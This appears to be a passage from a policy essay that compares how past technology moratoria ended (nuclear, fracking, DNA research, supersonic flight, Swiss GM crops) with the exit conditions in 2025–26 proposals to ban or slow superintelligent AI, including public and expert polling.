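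But nobody in California can meet the condition for lifting the ban. The commission found in 1978 that there was no approved way to dispose of the waste. Congress chose a site under Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, but the state fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. The United States still has no permanent storage site for this waste. If legislators mainly wanted to avoid creating waste that nobody could dispose of, the ban has lasted because it worked as they intended.

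Legislators had little reason to reconsider, because American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978 and then ordered no more for decades. Most of the cancelled reactors were planned for states without such a law. The condition may therefore have prevented almost no reactors from being built in its first thirty years.

California's law has no review date, which could matter more now that interest in nuclear power has revived. Plants have kept their used fuel on site for decades, and people who think this is safe enough see permanent disposal as the wrong test. The legislature never has to consider whether they are right. A bill introduced in the 2023–24 session, LegiScan's *CA AB65*, would have repealed the disposal condition, but it was still in the code in April 2026, according to CounselStack.

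Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia also barred new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. Their legislatures repealed those laws by ordinary majority votes in 2016, 2017 and 2022, respectively, although the federal waste problem was still unsolved. People who supported the laws because of the waste might feel cheated that the bans ended too soon, much as whaling countries feel cheated that theirs has lasted too long.

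### Fracking in New York

New York's halt on high-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, began as a delay while the state's environment department reviewed the technique, which releases gas from shale by forcing water, sand and chemicals into the rock. The review began in 2008, and the department issued no permits while it continued. Vinson & Elkins' *Global Traditional Energy Resources* calls this a de facto moratorium, like the European halt on new GM crops.

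The review had no deadline and took about seven years. In December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo and his officials announced that New York would ban fracking, and the ban took effect in June 2015. The state's health commissioner had concluded that the health effects were too uncertain to let fracking proceed. Developers thus bore the burden of proof, and lost because the evidence was inconclusive.

Delaying fracking gave New York a chance to learn from Pennsylvania, which allowed it in the same rock formation. Researchers could study the effects on people and water there without New York taking the risk. The price of natural gas also fell by more than half between 2008 and the end of 2014, so the state gave up less by not allowing fracking.

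Opponents of fracking then made the ban harder to undo. In 2019 State Senator Jen Metzger introduced a bill to give it "the permanence of law" (New York State Senate, *Senator Metzger Introduces Legislation*, 2019). A new governor's appointees can end a department's ban, but only the legislature can repeal a statute. Cuomo signed a statutory ban on 3 April 2020 as part of the budget. The same law started another conditional halt, on fracking with gelled propane, until the department had analysed its effects (*Hydrofracking Ban Codified in New York*).

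This case supports the critics' prediction that a temporary halt may become permanent, but not their explanation of why. The review ended, officials made a decision, and a majority of legislators later confirmed it.

### Two pauses on research

The pause on recombinant DNA ended quickly partly because the scientists who began it had said what would replace it. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from tumour viruses. The pause was to last until people understood the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The committee also called for the international meeting that took place at Asilomar the following February.

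The scientists at Asilomar agreed to match precautions to the risk of each experiment, so they did not have to decide whether all such research was safe. The least risky experiments required only ordinary laboratory practice, more dangerous ones required sealed facilities and weakened bacteria, and a few remained on hold. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned this plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as experiments did not produce the feared harms.

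Almost everyone at Asilomar was a scientist, but other people soon reached agreement too, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for three months, and later extended the halt. It appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. After months of hearings, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

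The Cambridge case is encouraging for Baylis, but it is small. The board had about eight members and a clear task, and it was judging the safety of a laboratory, not the moral status of embryos.

The US pause on gain-of-function research did not depend on consensus. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. An expert advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and a panel of federal officials began reviewing proposed experiments one at a time.

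Virologists and their critics still disagreed about whether the benefits of such work justified the risk of starting a pandemic. If the White House had required them to agree, the pause would probably have continued. Instead, officials had to produce a policy, which they could do over either side's objections.

That also made the settlement easy to reverse. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House replaced the existing policy, and gave officials 120 days to write the new one. Presidents can start or end these pauses without consensus. Neither pause made the research illegal, so privately funded laboratories could continue the work.

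### Supersonic flight over land

In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months to test how residents would react to the noise. By the end, about a quarter of those surveyed said they could not live with it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, partly because of such surveys (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*).

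The rule had no expiry date or exit condition, although the FAA acknowledged at the time that the rule could change, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency could have replaced it without a vote in Congress. For decades it had little reason to, because Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971 and Concorde, the only Western one to enter service, was loud, expensive to run and rare.

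The rule may have discouraged quieter designs because it limited speed, although the public's complaint was about noise. A company that designed a quiet supersonic jet would still have had to persuade the FAA to change the rule before airlines could fly it across the country, so investors had less reason to pay for the design. The ban did allow companies to get authorisation for test flights, and NASA built an experimental aircraft partly to learn how people on the ground react to a softer boom.

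On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and set an interim noise standard (PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*). Such an order does not lift a ban by itself, because an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments first. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, about seven months after the deadline for repeal. It called the ban "outdated" and cited growing commercial interest and flight techniques that keep sonic booms from reaching the ground (Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*). The ban was still in force in late August 2026, after the comment period had closed (DLA Piper, 2026).

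New evidence and new demand are both helping to end this ban, and their effects are hard to separate. Engineers had known for decades that a jet flying only slightly faster than sound can sometimes avoid a boom on the ground. More recently, companies wanted to sell such flights and a president wanted to help them. If the ban had covered the harm itself, such as noise above a certain level, a quiet enough aircraft would have been legal without new evidence or demand.

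### Switzerland's renewals

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in November 2005, with about 56% in favour. It was due to end in November 2010, but Parliament has since extended it to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and the end of 2030. The moratorium allows field trials and the sale of GM food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

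Switzerland's reasons for extending its moratorium on GM crops have changed. In 2009 the government wanted to "win time which can be used to develop scientific principles" (Swiss Federal Council, *GMO-free agriculture*, 2009). A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to GM crops. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, during a debate on the next four-year farm policy. Later the government wanted time to work out how to protect farmers who avoid GM crops and where others might grow them (Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, *Legal bases and requirements*).

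By 2025 the aim was to finish a separate law on newer techniques such as gene editing. Parliament had asked in 2022 for a draft by mid-2024, but in September 2024 the government was only announcing that it would write one (Swissinfo). A lower-house committee first proposed extending the moratorium to 2027, then agreed to 2030 after the government asked for more time. The lower house approved the 2030 date by 153 votes to 42 (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*). In June the upper house approved it with no votes against and two abstentions (Wild beim Wild, *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering*, 2025).

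These majorities would have met almost any threshold, so the Swiss ban does not depend on a minority veto. Parliament also renews it deliberately, whereas Congress largely renews its rider on embryos without noticing. Extending the ban has been an easy way for legislators to avoid a harder decision. Supporters of gene editing could vote for an extension because they expected a better law for gene-edited crops, and opponents could vote for it because it kept those crops out. Each extension also gave the government another reason not to finish the replacement law quickly.

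Critics of the moratorium can reasonably say that if the real reason for it was a lack of scientific knowledge, the 2012 research should have ended it. Supporters can answer that consumers and farmers may want to keep GM crops out whether or not the crops are dangerous. An expiry clause cannot resolve this disagreement, but because of it Parliament had to state a reason each time it extended the moratorium.

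### How typical these cases are

Six of the eight restrictions lasted longer than people who thought them temporary had hoped. This does not mean that three quarters of all moratoria do, because bans that last keep causing arguments, so people remember them. There seems to be no study that follows a full set of technology moratoria from the day each began.

A list of surviving bans can make long bans look more common than they are. Suppose governments start ten moratoria a year, of which nine last one year and one lasts fifty. After fifty years, 59 are in force at any time, and 50 of those (85%) are long ones, even though only a tenth of the moratoria started were long.

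Research on American federal agencies shows a similar contrast. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 organisations that existed in 1923, also 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis later found that 62% of agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Part of the gap arises because they defined an agency differently. Their samples also differed, since Kaufman's organisations had already survived until 1923, while Lewis counted new ones, including those that soon disappeared.

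Texas state agencies also provide some evidence on expiry clauses. Since the late 1970s, most of them have had a set date on which they close unless the legislature renews them, after a review by a commission. After several hundred reviews, the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or moved about 50 more, so renewal is usual but far from automatic. Bans on a technology could well lapse more often, because they may have fewer defenders than an agency, whose staff and clients will fight to keep it.

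Two American weapons bans were written to expire after ten years. Congress has repeatedly renewed one, a 1988 ban on guns that metal detectors cannot find. The other, a 1994 ban on many semi-automatic rifles known as assault weapons, lapsed in September 2004. Six months earlier, the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to extend it by amending a bill to protect gun makers from lawsuits, but had then rejected the whole bill 90 to 8. The ban ended although a majority of senators had voted to keep it, whereas critics of consensus conditions fear that a ban will remain when a majority wants to lift it.

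Only two of the eight cases, the sterile-seed recommendation and the recombinant DNA pause, came close to depending on consensus, so the cases provide the least evidence about the rule that critics fear most. The pause ended within months because scientists were eager to resume work and could accept precautions short of a full ban. The sterile-seed recommendation has lasted 26 years. The governments that disliked sterile seeds had nothing to gain by relaxing it, and no company with a product to sell was pressing them to do so.

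## How the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 would end

Since the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, lawmakers, campaigners and the head of one AI company have proposed bills, a draft treaty and a plan for slower development. None of these proposals would end a ban when scientists and the public reached a broad consensus. Some would make the ban permanent, and others would end it when a particular institution, such as a new government department, acted. Legislators have a practical reason to avoid a consensus condition, because anyone who could go to prison for building a system needs to be able to find out whether the ban is still in force.

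### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. In an announcement from Sanders's office three weeks earlier, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they had promised to "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, much as they would under the licensing system Tegmark wants.

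Ending the pause would therefore depend on politicians and officials. A president who wanted it to continue could leave posts empty, and Congress could refuse to fund them. The "fully staffed" test would also be hard to meet, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, asks only that the agency be "up and running" with rules and a process for reviewing models. A president who favoured the AI companies could instead fill the posts quickly with sympathetic officials, who could issue weak rules. The pause could last for years or end within months, whatever researchers had learned about safety.

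The bill's permanent ban would cover AI that could disempower humanity, as well as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. A broad range is a much lower threshold than the "essentially all" tasks in the Statement's preamble, so someone could sign the Statement and still think the bill bans too much.

The libertarian magazine Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the ban would take away products people already use. That would probably make it less durable than the recommendation on sterile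 seeds, which no company was trying to sell.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, AI that designs and builds better AI. He said the country could not let this go on unabated "until we have better control on the situation". His suggestion would restore an exit condition, but someone would still have to define "better control" and decide when the country had it.

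The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for an AI agency, but he opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until people had much better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what its developers intend.

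Anthony Aguirre proposed wording under which developers could build more capable systems "only if and when" they demonstrated to "a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient control. Marcus preferred this wording because it would give companies a reason to do the safety research. Aguirre co-founded the institute that published the Statement, yet his wording replaces scientific consensus with the judgment of an independent authority and does not mention public support.

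Marcus also objected that only an act of Congress could undo the ban. That is true of almost any prohibition in an American statute, including one its sponsors call temporary.

### A halt on building data centres

The legal difference can be small, as with the earlier bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* describes a moratorium of unspecified length.

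The bill, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the Statement's consensus condition in its opening findings, but its exit condition requires no consensus. The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws on several subjects:

- federal approval of AI products before release;
- protection of workers from displacement, and a public share of the wealth that AI companies create;
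- data centres that don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, that create union jobs, and that local communities may reject.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

Only the last requirement would have much legal force. The others would carry political weight, but a later Congress could ignore them and end the moratorium with a one-sentence law.

The five governments that halted approvals of GM crops in 1999 also demanded new laws, and their halt ended soon after those laws took effect. But they asked mainly for labelling and traceability, which were easy to recognise once adopted. It would be hard to tell whether a law would "ensure" that AI companies shared their wealth or that no data centre worsened climate change. The AI moratorium's longer list of conditions also gives more people a reason to oppose lifting it. A senator satisfied about safety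 could still refuse to end the moratorium because the jobs were not unionised.

The Secretary of Energy would have to report every three months on the data centres' water and energy use, emissions and jobs. The reports would not have to cover progress towards the exit condition.

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the bill. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

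An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has neither an expiry date nor an exit condition for its main ban. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quote from Sobel's bill matches the draft almost word for word, though other clauses may have changed. The draft would let ministers use regulations to add to the list of restricted skills and research, but lifting the ban would take a new Act. By contrast, the 2008 law on fertility treatment let ministers propose an exception for mitochondrial donation, and both Houses approved it.

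Parliament could pass that new Act by simple majority. A British ban on superintelligence would therefore be easier to repeal than an American one, provided the government found time for a vote.

The draft does put time limits on some of its other powers. If an AI system's dangerous skills approached a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop for up to six months. To renew the order, the Home Secretary would have to review the danger and give Parliament reasons, but Parliament would not have to vote.

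The Home Secretary would also prescribe precautions for AI developers, and would have to explain to Parliament how each one reduced a particular danger and why the precautions went no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review this justification at least every six months. A similar duty could accompany any ban, but here it covers only the precautions, so a government could keep the main ban for decades without having to justify it again.

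ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI that can damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, police, intelligence services or government. A system that outperformed people at every task but could not do this would fall outside the definition, so a developer might escape the main ban by proving that the authorities could always control the system. But getting that proof could itself be a crime, because the draft forbids work designed to improve skills such as hacking and manipulation, even as part of research for another purpose, and separately forbids automating AI research. Ball's objection to "until proven safe" applies strongly here.

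### A treaty with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a shorter version for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present it as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. They expect the treaty to last until researchers can deal with the dangers, "potentially decades".

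The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other uses it considered safe. The treaty therefore leaves more room than the British draft for research that might justify ending the ban.

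The treaty proposed by MIRI's researchers has no end date. An executive council, initially only the United States and China, could amend it by consensus and would call a review conference every three years. Other countries could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them. Either government on the council could therefore keep the ban in force against the wishes of every other country. The researchers chose a small council partly to keep the treaty flexible, since each extra veto would make it harder to change.

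A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then appeared to be building superintelligence, other countries could sabotage or attack its facilities, so leaving the treaty would not free it from the ban. The United States and China would be much harder to coerce than a small country, so in practice their withdrawal might end the arrangement.

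The two vetoes could also weaken the ban. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable systems with the same number of operations, so the limits may have to fall over time. The treaty restricts research into better methods, but the drafters accept that some progress may be impossible to stop. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a limit for 30 days, but either government could then refuse to extend the change. Either government could block a surprise inspection on its own territory, although the other would still have its intelligence services.

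### A slowdown that ends by default

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a much weaker restriction at the end of November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026) because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He suggests a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI.

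On 7 December Amodei described the speed limits as waiting periods, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). They would give companies and regulators time to finish safety tests before AI helped build the next generation of AI. He also supports delaying or blocking the release of a model that poses a serious safety risk.

A waiting period reverses the default, because development continues when the period ends unless somebody stops it. Dissenters would have no veto and would have to persuade whoever had the power to block a model. Like an expiry date, a waiting period can run out before researchers have answered the safety question. The power to block dangerous models would address that problem if the people who held it were independent and willing to use it.

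Neither side welcomed the plan warmly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) reports safety experts' warning that the plan would still allow dangerous progress. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The rules Amodei proposes would apply to his own company, which is a reason to examine them carefully but does not show that they are wrong.

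### Who could block each exit

| Restriction | What would end it | If nobody acts | Who could keep it in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Repeal by Congress | Ban stays | Either house, 41 senators or, usually, the president |
| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | A working department with rules | Pause stays | The president, or a Congress that withholds funding |
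| Sanders's data centre moratorium | New laws, one of which ends it expressly | Moratorium stays | Either house, 41 senators or, usually, the president |
| ControlAI's draft ban | A new Act of Parliament | Ban stays | The government or a majority of MPs |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Agreement between the council's members | Ban stays | The United States or China |
| Amodei's waiting period | The passage of time | Development continues | A regulator with power to block a model |

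Under these proposals, dissenting scientists or citizens could keep a ban in force only by influencing a government or legislature. In the United States, a small minority might still be able to keep one in force. The 21 least populous states have about 11% of the population but elect 42 senators, one more than the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster.

Those 41 senators could also stop Congress from passing a ban in the first place. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the present Congress ends that month, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

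### Public support

None of the proposals would require anyone to measure the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement demands. The Future of Life Institute bases its claims about public opinion on its own autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 5% supported the status quo of fast, largely unregulated development. The 64% on the Statement's side included people who wanted to wait until superhuman AI was "proven safe and controllable" and people who thought nobody should ever develop it.

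People who want proof and people who said "never" would both support a ban today, but they might disagree about when to lift it. The first group could change their minds if they received proof, while the second presumably would not. If lifting the ban required 75% public support, a "never" group larger than a quarter of the public could keep it in force on its own.

Other polls have found similar caution. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 63% of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Gallup did not ask about a ban, and people who want safety rules may not want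 one.

These polls suggest that superintelligence does not now have strong public buy-in. They are weaker evidence of a consensus for banning it, since 63% and 64% would fall just short of a two-thirds threshold. All three predate the systems and political arguments of 2026.

### Scientific agreement

Scientists are also far from agreeing that developers will build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked to suppose that AI could outperform people at every task, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Even if a law treated any risk below 10% as safe, which few people would accept, only 62% of these researchers would have judged the technology safe.

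More recent surveys show that worry about AI does not always lead to support for a ban. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But in a survey published the same year by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about 70% of 475 respondents opposed halting research on human-level AI until developers could fully control it. Some of them might support a narrower halt that covered only superintelligence, which would be more capable than human-level AI. Still, the result suggests that when the Statement called for a prohibition, scientists had no consensus in favor of it.

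Prominent individuals are divided in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, and Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023. Both signed the Statement. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, yet he opposes a pause. Their estimates are close, so much of the disagreement must be about whether a prohibition would reduce the danger or let a less careful developer build the banned technology first. Better safety tests could bring scientists closer to agreement about a particular system, but they would not show whether China and the United States would keep a promise to stop.
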